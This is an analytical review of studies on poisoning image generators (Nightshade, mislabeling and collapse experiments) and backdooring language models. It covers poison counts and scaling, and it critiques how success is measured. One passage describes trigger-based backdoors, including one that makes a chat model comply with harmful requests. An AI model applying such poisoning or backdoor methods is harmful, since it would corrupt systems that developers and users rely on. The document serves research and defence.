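Shan and colleagues poisoned increasing numbers of concepts at once, using 100 Nightshade samples per concept, both in SDXL and in the model they trained from scratch. They measured overall performance by the average CLIP score between generated pictures and their prompts. Pictures of random noise scored 0.20. The shares below are calculated on the assumption that they added the poison to the clean data instead of replacing part of it.

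| Concepts poisoned | Poison samples | Poison share of SDXL's update set | SDXL score | Poison share of the data used from scratch | Score from scratch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% or 17% | 0.27 | 1% | 0.29 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% or 33% | 0.24 | 2.4% | 0.27 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% or 50% | 0.21 | 4.8% | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 50% or 67% | Not reported | 9.1% | 0.22 |

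SDXL seems more fragile by number of poisoned concepts, since its score fell to 0.24 with 250 and the new model's took 500. But the new model reached that score with a smaller share of poison, less than a twentieth of its training data compared with a fifth to a third of SDXL's update set. Whole-model collapse is therefore not just a side effect of updating a finished model on a small, heavily poisoned dataset.

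Ding and colleagues used dirty-label poison to compare the two starting points and found the opposite. They updated finished models on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poison samples per concept, so poison made up 8% of the pairs for 100 concepts, 20% for 250 and 40% for 500. They also trained models from scratch on 150,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pictures whose CLIP score passed the researchers' threshold for matching the prompt.

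| Concepts poisoned | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | Trained from scratch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% | 91% | 88% | 76% |
| 100 | 65% | 85% | 56% | 64% |
| 250 | 43% | 81% | 52% | 54% |
| 500 | 36% | 72% | 47% | 52% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 54 percentage points of accuracy and the new model lost 24. The new model started with lower accuracy, so it had less to lose, but it also lost a smaller proportion, about a third compared with three-fifths for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

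The paper is inconsistent about how much poison the new model received. The setup description gives a constant 0.08% of the dataset per concept, which would be 120 samples in a set of 150,000 pairs, but the results section gives 40 samples per concept. With 500 concepts, the total would be 60,000 samples (40% of the training data) using the first figure and 20,000 (13%) using the second.

The difficulty values make it almost certain that the poison share was constant. In the 50,000-pair sets, the average image-caption distance F rose roughly in proportion to the poison share, from 0.514 with no poison to 0.703 at 40%. In the 150,000-pair set, it rose from 0.513 to 0.703, whereas a poison share of 13% should have produced only about 0.58. Ding and colleagues explain the match by saying that the two datasets have the same poison ratio, so the 40 samples are probably a mistake in the text.

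On that reading, the comparison is fair in terms of share, and the finished Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worse. The weighted-sum formula implies that it should have suffered less. Its difficulty should be an average of the clean original data, presumably around 0.44, and the poisoned update set, at 0.59, which is lower than the 0.59 faced by the new model. The researchers caution that the difficulty a model can withstand depends on its architecture and other details. The formula may therefore describe how poison makes a given kind of model worse but be unable to predict which of two models will do better.

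The finished models also differ greatly from one another. At 500 concepts, SDXL scored only five points below the model trained from scratch, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored twenty points above it. Stable Diffusion 2.1's high score is misleading, since many of its pictures were blocks of a single colour, and the share with acceptable visual quality fell from 95% to 29%. Ding and colleagues suspect that the image encoders or decoders of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 work poorly on the meaningless latents that a collapsing denoiser produces. If so, some of the damage that might be attributed to starting from a finished model comes from those components.

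The two studies can disagree because the share of poisoned data isn't the only thing that matters. In the Nightshade experiment, a share of about 9% meant 1,000 poisoned words for the new model but only 100 for SDXL, if SDXL's update set was the larger one. Ding and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned concepts overwhelms the model, because each one ties its own word to images of another concept. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to instability caused by conflicting links between images and text. If only a few words are poisoned, the conflict may stay manageable. Ding and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and poisoned eight of the classes. The model still drew the other two correctly 87% of the time, although poison made up about a third of the data.

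Collapse also seems to depend less on how common the attacked words are. When Ding and colleagues poisoned 500 words ranked between 1,500 and 2,000 in frequency, 39% of the pictures for words they had not attacked were usable, compared with 38% when they poisoned the 500 most frequent words. The number of clean images per concept made little difference here, although it is central to the case for attacking a single word. We therefore can't predict when a whole model will fail simply by multiplying an estimate of how many images it takes to corrupt "dog".

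The damage, like that from the single-word attack, is slow to repair. Ding and colleagues took a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that had collapsed after clean-label poisoning of 500 concepts and trained it further on clean data. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 70% after 10,000 clean images, but only to 73% after 30,000, about halfway back to 90%. They concluded that reverting to a copy saved before the attack would probably be more efficient. To do that, a developer must have kept such a copy and noticed the problem.

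### Controls that would isolate the starting model

Each of these comparisons changes more than the starting point. The new models are smaller than SDXL, were trained on different data and, in the mislabeling study, were given more poison per concept. A cleaner test would use the same architecture, clean images and poison samples throughout, and vary only when the poison enters training.

Shan and colleagues already had most of what they would need to test this. Their model trained from scratch used a million pairs and took eight days on one high-end processor. One copy could train on all million pairs with 100 poison samples spread evenly throughout. A second could train first on 900,000 clean pairs, then on the remaining 100,000 together with the same poison. Both would need to see every image the same number of times, with the same learning rate at each stage of training. If the second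 copy produced more wrong pictures, the difference would measure how much starting from a finished model helps the attack. Each copy would also need a matching version trained without poison, to separate the effect of the attack from any damage done by the order of training. Training all four models would take about a month on a single processor.

Further runs could separately vary the factors that an update normally changes together. Putting the poison in the first 100,000 pairs would test how much recency matters. Changing the number of passes and the learning rate while keeping the poison fixed would show how much of the effect comes from intensive training. Mixing some of the original 900,000 pairs back into the update would show how well the poison works when the model also trains on older clean images. If a small amount of old data sharply reduced the success rate, the published results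 would depend heavily on leaving that data out.

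## What happens when the model is trained from scratch?

Poison also works on generators trained from scratch, at least on small ones. Shan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained new models that produced wrong images for the attacked words more than 95% of the time. But these models learned from only a million and about half a million image-caption pairs, respectively, and a web-scale collection holds hundreds of times more. To judge what the same attacks would do at that scale, we need to know how the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of clean data.

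### Two small models

Shan and colleagues used only a million of the 3.3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, which did little harm to picture quality. Without poison, the model's Fréchet Inception Distance was 17.5, compared with 16.8 for a version trained on the whole collection. The CLIP classifier accepted more than 92% of the clean model's pictures, so bad training can explain at most a small part of the failures under attack.

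The table compares the number of poison samples per concept with the size of the whole dataset and with the number of clean images related to each concept, which averages 2,260.

| Poison | Samples | Share of the million pairs | Relative to related clean images | Wrong pictures (CLIP classifier) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nightshade | 50 | 0.005% | 2% | 70–80% |
| Nightshade | 200 | 0.02% | 9% | 96% |
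| Plain dirty-label | 500 | 0.05% | 22% | 77% |
| Plain dirty-label | 1,000 | 0.1% | 44% | 92% |

The researchers reached 96% with poison made using a clean copy of the same model, which a real attacker wouldn't have because they must post images before the new model exists. When the researchers made the 200 samples with Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL or DeepFloyd instead, the success rate was still 87% to 90%.

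Wu and colleagues trained a model from scratch with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 architecture, using training pairs from LAION-Aesthetic. They targeted 25 concepts with 500 poison samples each. Together, these samples made up 2.5% of the dataset, or 0.1% per concept. The attack succeeded 97% of the time.

This result is harder to interpret because they report no clean model trained in the same way. Their 9% baseline comes from the finished Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had far more training. A small new model may draw many things badly without any attack, and every bad picture counts as a success for the attacker. When Ding and colleagues trained a generator on 150,000 clean pairs, 24% of its pictures failed to match the prompt. Even with a baseline that high, the poison would account for most of the 97%, but its exact effect is unknown. The 97% is also based on only one model and ten pictures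 per concept.

This run also doesn't test what happens when clean images greatly outnumber the poison. If the concepts were as common as those in the Nightshade study, half a million pairs would contain about 820 clean images related to each one. The 500 poison samples would be 61% of that number, the same proportion as 100 samples in an update set of 100,000 pairs. The true proportion may be lower, because Wu and colleagues chose their concepts from the 100 most common in the dataset. Still, the experiment mainly shows that the attack doesn't need a finished model to start from.

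### How much more poison does a common word need?

Shan and colleagues tested this on their new model. They added clean LAION-5B images related to the attacked concept, then measured how many Nightshade samples it took to push the success rate above 90%. The number of samples needed rose linearly with the number of related clean images, averaging 2% of it.

They also compared 15 objects that differ in how often they appear in the training data. Plain dirty-label poison worked better on the rarer ones. The correlation between rarity and success was strong when they included images with related captions, such as "puppy" for "dog", and weak when they counted only captions with the word itself. This supports the idea that poison has to outweigh everything the model learns about a concept, including what it learns from related words.

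At web scale, the 2% relation works out to nearly 20,000 poison samples for an average concept. The table applies the same relation to individual words, using their frequencies in LAION-Aesthetic.

| Word | Related clean images in 600 million pairs | Poison samples at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Alien" | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| "Anime" | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| "Dragon" | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Average attacked concept | 986,000 | 19,700 |
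| "Face" | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| "Portrait" | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

By this rule, a hundred samples would be enough only for a concept with about 5,000 related images. "Alien", the rarest of the ten popular prompt words in the paper, has 14 times that many. Shan and colleagues write in their abstract that the number of training samples for a typical concept is "on the order of thousands". That fits their small model, but the concepts they attacked are far more common in web-scale data.

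Still, 20,000 samples would be only 0.003% of 600 million pairs. Earlier work on image classifiers had led researchers to expect that an attacker would need to control several percent of the training data, or even 20%, which here would be 120 million images. The extrapolation weakens the headline figure of a hundred images but supports the argument behind it, that an attacker doesn't have to outweigh the whole dataset.

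#### How far does the line reach?

The extrapolation assumes that the amount of poison needed keeps growing at the same rate from 2,260 related images to 986,000. It also assumes that a small generator trained on Conceptual Captions responds to poison the same way as a much larger one trained on the web.

The 2% figure is too low even at the small end. Two percent of 2,260 is 45 samples, which should have been enough for a 90% success rate, but the reported rate for 50 samples is only 70% to 80%. Interpolating between that result and the 96% for 200 samples puts the 90% mark at roughly 150 samples, or about 7% of the related clean images.

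One possible explanation is that the attack needs a minimum number of samples however little clean data there is. The ratio would then start high and fall as clean images were added, and 2% would be an average over the range tested. The poison needed would grow by less than 2 samples for every 100 extra clean images, so the estimate of 20,000 would be too high. If the attack needed 150 samples against 2,260 clean images and the ratio fell to 2% at 10,000 clean images, a straight line through those two points would reach about 6,500 samples at 986,000 clean images. If the ratio fell to 2% only at 20,000 clean images, the line would reach about 14,000 samples.

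The number of poison samples needed also might not rise in a straight line with the number of clean images. Training changes a model's weights most when its predictions are poor. Once a generator has learned to draw dogs well, another ordinary dog photograph probably changes it very little, while a poison sample still produces a large error. Extra clean images would then add less and less resistance to poisoning. But developers usually go through a huge dataset fewer times than a small one, so each poison sample would have fewer chances to affect the model, which could raise the number needed.

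The figure of 20,000 is therefore a rough guide to the order of magnitude. It is also the only estimate here based on measuring how clean and poisoned images compete in a generator trained from scratch.

### When a fixed number is enough

In other experiments, a few hundred or a thousand poison samples can work in very large datasets. Those experiments involved a different sort of goal, so they don't necessarily contradict the 2% relation.

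The largest from-scratch poisoning experiment on image data is the CLIP experiment in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The researchers picked ten labels, such as "apple", and one unrelated image for each. For each label, they took 1,000 images in LAION-400M whose captions contained it and replaced them with the chosen image. The trained model mislabeled six of the ten chosen images.

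The 60% success rate comes from only ten targets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The researchers also ran ten attacks of another kind in the same model, each pairing a harmless image with 1,000 captions marked as unsafe. Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which relies on CLIP, then flagged about nine of the ten images. The researchers ran all twenty attacks in one model because training CLIP again for each would have cost too much.

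A thousand copies of an image are a small share of 400 million images, but over 32 passes through the data, the model trained on each chosen image 32,000 times and on an ordinary image only 32 times. The attack also left the meaning of "apple" unchanged, so CLIP could keep matching apples with the word "apple" while learning one exception.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a similar goal in *ToxicTextCLIP*. They paired a chosen image with misleading captions during CLIP's training and reported success rates of up to 95.83%. They also found that, in a collection of about a million texts, more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 captions suitable for an attack. Many concepts are scarce in datasets of that size, which is another reason to be careful about applying results from a million pairs to hundreds of millions.

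#### Language models and the constant 250

The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned documents comes from language models, which learn to predict text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They wanted each model to write gibberish whenever a secret trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random words.

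A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. To check this, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The attack was about as effective each time, so the amount of clean text itself seems to matter little for this attack.

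They found the same pattern when they trained finished models further. In one experiment, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, but the extra examples were harmless requests unrelated to the attack. The clean examples closest to the poison were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was supposed to refuse, and the researchers always used as many of these as poison samples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison, but it didn't test the effect of a large amount of contradictory data.

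Souly and colleagues note that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more poison. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### What does the poison have to outweigh?

Both findings can be true, because the number of poisoned samples needed can stay roughly constant for a secret trigger and still rise with dataset size for a common word. Clean data hardly ever contains the trigger, so even a billion more ordinary documents would add almost nothing to counteract the poison. A larger web collection does, however, contain more captioned dogs, which counteract poison aimed at the word "dog".

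*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model that makes the difference clear. The model has to estimate many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about only one of them. We can think of each quantity as a concept, though the theory is about language models and doesn't mention images.

Suppose that the correct value of one quantity is c and that the clean examples of it have a total weight of S. An attacker adds n poison examples, each with a weight of 1 and a false value of c + h. If we ignore the limits that the theory places on extreme values, the estimate is a weighted average:

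estimate = (S·c + n·(c + h)) / (S + n) = c + h·n / (S + n)

When there is no clean data, S is zero and a single poison example moves the estimate by the full amount h. When S is large, the number of poison examples, n, has to grow in proportion to S to move the estimate by the same amount. Shan and colleagues found this linear relationship for ordinary words.

By the formula, moving the estimate by one unit requires n to be about 2% of S when h is 50, and 25% when h is 5. More potent samples therefore reduce the number an attacker needs, which may be why Nightshade needs so many fewer images than plain dirty-label poison. But the number still grows with S, so a method that works with 200 samples in a small dataset may need thousands in a large one.

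Real networks need more than one example to learn a new association, whereas under this model one is enough when S is zero. In the language-model experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed, which suggests that there is a minimum. The simplest account that fits all these results is that an attack needs a minimum number of samples, perhaps one or two hundred, plus a number proportional to the amount of clean data that contradicts it. That second number is close to zero for a trigger, but for "portrait" it would make up nearly the whole total.

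Halder and colleagues themselves were interested in how much a given share of poison, ε, damages a model overall. With the limit on extreme values held fixed, they found two regimes:

- If each quantity has only a few clean examples, the damage is proportional to ε. A single poison example can ruin the quantity it lands on, and ε determines how many quantities are hit.
- If each quantity has plenty of clean examples, the damage is proportional to ε². Every quantity receives some poison, but the clean data dilutes it.

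Cutting the poison share to a tenth would therefore reduce the damage to a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second. The exponents change when the limit is adjusted to suit the amount of poison, but the two cases remain distinct. Simulations of the model matched the predictions.

This is only an analogy for attacks on image generators. The theory assumes that poison is spread at random over all quantities, while Nightshade aims it at one concept. The theory also assumes that the quantities are independent, but poisoning "dog" affects "puppy" too. Still, it helps explain why one rule is unlikely to cover a web-scale dataset, which contains both very common words and names that appear only a few times. A few hundred images could plausibly corrupt a little-known artist's name in a generator trained on 600 million pairs, even if "dog" needed tens of thousands.

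### What would a larger test cost?

A direct test would be to train a generator from scratch on a much larger dataset and see whether a few hundred poison samples still work. Two figures that Shan and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of the cost: eight processor-days for a million pairs, and the equivalent of $4 per processor-hour for the first Stable Diffusion. The table assumes that training time grows in proportion to the data and that the model stays the same size.

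| Training pairs | Related images for an average concept | Poison samples at 2% | Processor-days | Cost per model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 2,260 | 45 | 8 | $770 |
| 10 million | 16,400 | 330 | 80 | $7,700 |
| 100 million | 164,000 | 3,300 | 800 | $77,000 |
| 600 million | 986,000 | 19,700 | 4,800 | $461,000 |

The last row is reasonably close to the $600,000 reported for the first Stable Diffusion, so the method isn't badly wrong. A model as large as SDXL would cost more. But a comparable model would probably cost less today, because these prices are several years old, newer processors are faster, and developers have since designed some generators, such as PixArt-α, to train quickly.

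Many university groups could afford to train on ten million pairs, but that might not settle the question. Under the 2% relation, the attack would need about 330 samples, which is too close to the 150 or so that seem to be needed at a million pairs. At 100 million pairs, the relation gives 3,300, which would be easy to tell apart from a fixed requirement of a few hundred. With a matching clean model, that test would cost about $154,000 at the old prices, which is expensive for an academic study but modest for a company that trains its own generators.

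Researchers could get many results from one poisoned model. As in the CLIP experiment, they could attack several unrelated words at once, giving some 100 samples and others 1,000 or 10,000. They would have to keep the number of attacked words small to avoid damaging the model as a whole.

A much cheaper experiment could test part of the question first. Researchers could take the million pairs from the Nightshade study and add 986,000 clean pictures of dogs and related animals. The dataset would have only about two million pairs, but it would contain as much clean data for "dog" as a web-scale dataset has for an average concept. Training each model would take about 16 days on one processor and cost around $1,500. About half of the pictures would show dogs or related animals, a far larger share than on the web, so the result wouldn't carry over directly to a commercial generator. But if 200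 Nightshade samples still corrupted "dog", the 2% relation would be badly wrong at large numbers, and the case for taking the headline figure literally would be much stronger.

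## Does the success rate depend on whether CLIP or people judge?

For attacks on a single word, the success rate depends only slightly on whether CLIP or people judge. Where Shan and colleagues report both, the rate judged by people is at most six percentage points higher than the rate judged by CLIP. The choice of judge matters far more when poison damages a whole model. In one experiment by Ding and colleagues, 85% of the pictures passed a CLIP test for matching the prompt, but only 18% also passed a test of visual quality. Studies also define success differently, which can matter as much as who judges it.

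### The scoring rules

Suppose an attacker wants the word "dog" to produce pictures of cats. Researchers prompt the poisoned model for dogs, collect n pictures, and need a rule for which ones count as successes. In the formulas below, s(x, t) is the CLIP score between picture x and text t.

Shan and colleagues used a CLIP classifier with a fixed list of labels, L, and counted any label other than the target concept as a success:

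label(x) = the label l in L with the highest s(x, l)

attack success rate = (number of pictures with label(x) ≠ "dog") / n

The list contained the 91 attacked objects for object words and the 30 attacked styles for style words. Wu and colleagues applied the same rule with the 100 most common concepts in their image collection. Clean models scored below 8% in the Nightshade study and about 9% in the mislabeling study.

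Ding and colleagues compared each picture only with its own prompt and accepted it if the CLIP score exceeded a threshold θ:

accuracy = (number of pictures with s(x, prompt) > θ) / n

The equivalent of a success rate is one minus this accuracy. The measure compares each image only with its prompt, not with other labels, so a picture of a cat counts as a dog if it scores high enough against "a photo of dog".

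Both rules test whether the target concept is missing. Researchers who study backdoors more often test whether the destination concept has appeared. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, planted backdoors in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, with a Cyrillic letter that looks like "o" as the trigger. They reported the average CLIP score between the pictures and the destination prompt:

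destination similarity = (s(x₁, destination) + … + s(xₙ, destination)) / n

They also reported a success rate, the share of pictures that get a "yes" from a model. For objects and styles, they trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each destination, such as one that detects cups. For actions and whole scenes, they asked BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about images, a yes-or-no question about each picture.

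*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering nine backdoor attacks, proposed GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as a judge for most kinds of attack. It used GPT-4o to estimate how often the destination appeared and, separately, how often the image still matched the rest of the prompt. If an attack is meant to turn a dog on a bench into a cat on a bench, an image of a cat in a tree passes the first test but fails the second.

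The table shows how some of these rules would probably score five pictures that a poisoned model might produce for "a photo of a dog".

| Picture | CLIP classifier: any label but "dog" | CLIP score with the prompt below a threshold | Cat detector | People: does the prompt describe the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear picture of a cat | Success | Usually success | Success | Success |
| A fox | Failure if "dog" is the closest label on the list | Uncertain | Failure | Probably success |
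| A dog beside a cat | Uncertain | Failure | Success | Probably failure |
| A dog with six legs | Failure | Failure | Failure | Uncertain |
| A block of one colour | Nearly always success | Often failure | Failure | Success |

Readers can make a rough adjustment for a judge's mistakes. Let w be the true share of wrong pictures, a the share of correct pictures that the judge wrongly rejects, and b the share of wrong pictures that it catches. The reported success rate p is then:

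p = w·b + (1 − w)·a

If the judge catches every wrong picture (b = 1) and wrongly rejects 9% of correct ones, the 95% success rate that Wu and colleagues reported for 125 poison samples per concept falls to 94.5%, and their 58% for 25 samples falls to 54%. False alarms therefore have little effect on the main results. b is harder to measure because someone has to look at the pictures.

### "Not a dog" and "a cat" are different claims

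To support the Nightshade abstract's claim of complete control over a prompt, Shan and colleagues would need to show how often the destination concept appears. Their classifier had already labelled every picture, so they could have counted the ones labelled "cat". But both Nightshade and the mislabeling study count any label other than the target concept as a success.

Both groups support the stronger claim with examples instead. Shan and colleagues show SDXL pictures in which the destination is recognisable once the model has trained on 100 or more poison samples. They also show cross-attention maps in which the region tied to "hat" takes the shape of a banana. Wu and colleagues write that the pictures often match the destination, but give no number.

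Ding and colleagues provide better evidence, although they didn't count destinations either. They poisoned one concept in each of five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with poison making up 1% of the training data. Only 12% of the pictures for the attacked words passed the CLIP threshold, but 92% passed the visual quality test. A model that had broken down would have failed both tests. These pictures looked good but showed the wrong thing, as expected if the attack replaces one concept with another.

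When the classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, a small change can also count as a success. Shan and colleagues describe their concepts as distinct in meaning, but the list of styles in their appendix includes "Cubism", "Analytical Cubism" and "Synthetic Cubism", as well as Early, High and Northern Renaissance. A slightly altered Cubist painting counts as a success if the classifier labels it "Analytical Cubism" instead of "Cubism". The object list also includes similar labels, such as "desk" and "table".

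The researchers found that plain dirty-label poison corrupted styles more easily than objects. They suggested that this is because a style affects the whole picture, while an object fills only part of it. Similarity between the style labels could also explain some of the difference. The clean models' low error rate shows that the classifier could usually tell similar styles apart, but not that it could do so equally well when pictures were slightly damaged.

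Destination rules make the opposite error. When Chen and colleagues wanted "dog" to produce a cup, their classifier checked only for a cup, so a dog sitting next to one would count as a complete success. Their success rate for actions, such as changing "pointing" to "touching", peaked at about 76%. They suggest that actions depend partly on components of the generator that they didn't attack, but BLIP-VQA may also have missed some pictures in which the action did change. Prompting an unaltered model for "a boy touching a dog" would show how often BLIP-VQA recognises the action, but the paper doesn't report a success rate for this.

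### A threshold that fixes the answer for the clean model

Ding and colleagues set their threshold at 0.236 because 10% of the pictures from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 model scored below it, so that model's accuracy is 90% by construction. A much better or worse generator would also have scored 90% if they had set the threshold from its own pictures.

The 90% is still a usable baseline for measuring a fall in the success rate, but it doesn't show that nine in ten clean pictures were right or that the rest were wrong. Clean SDXL scored 88% and a clean model trained from scratch scored 76%, but these figures are relative to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers looked at pictures on both sides of the cutoff and judged it fair, but they don't report how often they disagreed with it.

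The threshold is also close to the average score for clean pictures. Their mean score was 0.273, with a standard deviation of 0.028, and a picture fails if it scores just 0.037 below that mean. Small changes in style or composition could therefore make a correct picture fail.

The rule nevertheless seems to work well for attacks on a single word. In the five single-concept runs, 83% of pictures for other words passed, compared with 12% for the attacked words. On average, at most 12% of the wrong pictures passed, and fewer if some of the passing pictures for the attacked words were right.

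The difference between the same group's ImageNet and Stable Diffusion 1.5 results is much smaller than the figures suggest. In the ImageNet experiment, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose among 1,000 classes. It recognised the right object in 1.3% of pictures for the poisoned classes when 10 classes were poisoned, in 0.2% when 50 were, and in none when 100 were. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiment with 100 poisoned concepts, 64% of pictures for the attacked words passed the CLIP threshold.

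Ding and colleagues attribute the lower ImageNet figures to their metric, which penalises mismatched pictures more heavily. That is probably part of the reason, since choosing the right one of 1,000 classes, including individual dog breeds, is harder than passing a threshold. But the ImageNet update also lacked correct pictures of the poisoned classes, while the Stable Diffusion update included clean pairs drawn at random. When the attack on a single word was strong, the CLIP threshold gave 12%, much closer to 1.3% than to 64%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between the experiments rather than from the judge. Scoring the same pictures under both rules would show how much each contributes.

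Trained classifiers also make errors. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned classes, the classifier recognised the right object in 80% of pictures for the poisoned classes but only 62% for the others. The researchers note that results on this dataset vary a great deal between classes, so the outcome can depend on which classes are poisoned. The higher score for the poisoned classes does not show that poisoning improved the model's pictures.

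### How blocks of colour passed

The threshold failed badly for Stable Diffusion 2.1. After the researchers poisoned 100 concepts, 85% of the model's pictures still passed, although many were a single block of colour. The problem showed up in the group's other test, which accepts pictures with an aesthetics score above 6.5. A model built on CLIP assigns this score for visual appeal.

The last two columns of the table below give the CLIP pass rate separately for pictures that passed the aesthetics test and pictures that failed it. Both rates are calculated from the published percentages.

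| Concepts poisoned in Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Passed CLIP threshold | Passed aesthetics test | Passed both | CLIP pass rate, good-looking pictures | CLIP pass rate, other pictures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 91% | 95% | 89% | 94% | 42% |
| 100 | 85% | 29% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 250 | 81% | 28% | 17% | 61% | 89% |
| 500 | 72% | 29% | 12% | 41% | 84% |

In the clean model, good-looking pictures were much more likely to match the prompt. After poisoning, ugly pictures passed the CLIP test more often than good-looking ones. Many of the good-looking pictures were presumably clear images of the wrong thing, which CLIP could detect. A block of colour shows nothing that conflicts with the prompt, which may be why it scored just high enough to pass.

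This didn't happen in every model. When the researchers poisoned 500 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, hardly any of the pictures that failed the aesthetics test passed the CLIP threshold. The same threshold can therefore pass a larger share of one model's failures than of another's, so comparing models by CLIP accuracy alone is risky.

With 100 poisoned concepts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 looked the most robust of the three finished models by CLIP accuracy. It was the least robust by the share of pictures that passed both tests, since only 18% of its pictures did, compared with 58% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50% for SDXL. Ding and colleagues recommend the combined measure for this reason.

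A CLIP classifier has to label every picture, including the blocks of colour, which contain nothing to favour the correct label. If it gave every block the same label from a list of 100, the blocks would count as correct for one concept and as successful attacks for the other 99. The rule that Wu and colleagues used would therefore record nearly all of these pictures as successes, whereas the threshold recorded most of them as accurate.

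### How much is a CLIP score of 0.27 worth?

CLIP scores can in principle range from −1 to 1, but scores for generated pictures fall in a narrow range. In the collapse tests by Shan and colleagues, clean SDXL, a leading generator of the time, scored only 0.13 higher than random noise.

When they poisoned 100 concepts, SDXL's score fell to 0.27. The drop is 18% of the clean model's score, but 46% of the gap between that score and the score for noise. The table shows their results rescaled so that noise is 0% and the clean model is 100%. This includes the Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower raw values are better.

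| Model | CLIP score | Rescaled | Fréchet Inception Distance | Rescaled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean SDXL | 0.33 | 100% | 15.0 | 100% |
| SDXL, 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 54% | 28.5 | 61% |
| AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 | 0.26 | 46% | 35.5 | 40% |
| SDXL, 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 31% | 39.6 | 28% |
| SDXL, 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 8% | 47.4 | 6% |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 0% | 49.4 | 0% |

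The two measures agree closely after rescaling, which is some reassurance that the CLIP score tracked real damage here. But the published scores have only two decimals, and 0.01 is about 8% of the range, so small differences between models aren't informative.

CLIP scores from different papers can't be compared without a shared reference point. Chen and colleagues multiplied their scores by 100, and images from their clean Stable Diffusion 3 model scored about 15 against their prompts. On the same scale, random noise scored 20 in the Nightshade paper. Stable Diffusion 3's images obviously match their prompts better than noise does, so the two groups must have used different versions of CLIP, different prompts or different calculations.

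Even within one paper, similar scores can accompany failure on one task and success on another. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of planting a backdoor that swaps one object for another in SDXL. The methods had success rates of 6%, 46%, 98% and 100%, with average similarities to the destination prompt of 18.1, 20.8, 23.7 and 24.9. Similarity rose with the success rate, but only by about seven points from the least successful method to the most successful. For backdoors that changed the picture's style, two methods had 100% success with similarities of 17.8 and 16.7, both lower than that of the object-swapping method with 6% success.

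The average also doesn't show how much scores vary between pictures. A middling average could mean that half the pictures show the destination clearly, or that all of them resemble it slightly. A success rate distinguishes these cases better if the judge is reliable.

### How people rated the pictures

Shan and colleagues recruited 185 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each 20 randomly selected pictures. The participants rated how accurately the prompt described each picture, on a five-point scale from "not accurate at all" to "very accurate". The two lowest ratings counted as a success for the attack, so a picture with the middle rating counted as correct even if the participant had serious doubts about it.

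The researchers report that people generally gave higher success rates than CLIP. For plain dirty-label poison and the model trained from scratch, the success rate was 82% with 500 samples and 98% with 1,000 when people judged, compared with 77% and 92% when CLIP did. For finished models with 750 samples, it was 85% with either judge.

If people were always right and CLIP wrongly rejected 8% of correct pictures, then by the formula for a judge's mistakes, CLIP caught 92% of wrong pictures for 500 samples, 94% for 1,000 and 99% for the finished models. Under these assumptions, CLIP's success rates were slightly too low because it missed some wrong pictures.

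These estimates are uncertain because each comes from a small number of ratings. The study collected about 3,700 ratings across four models, two kinds of poison and several poison counts for each combination. If there were five counts per combination, each result would come from about 90 ratings. A rate of 82% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 88%, which includes CLIP's 77%. The interval for 98% would start at about 93%, just above CLIP's 92%. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person rated 20 pictures and some people are stricter than others.

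Equal success rates also don't show that CLIP and people agreed about individual pictures. Where both rates were 85%, the 15% judged to be failed attacks could have been the same pictures or completely different ones. If CLIP and people judged the same set of pictures, they could have disagreed on up to 30% of them. The paper doesn't report how often CLIP and people agreed on a picture, how often two people agreed, or confidence intervals for the ratings.

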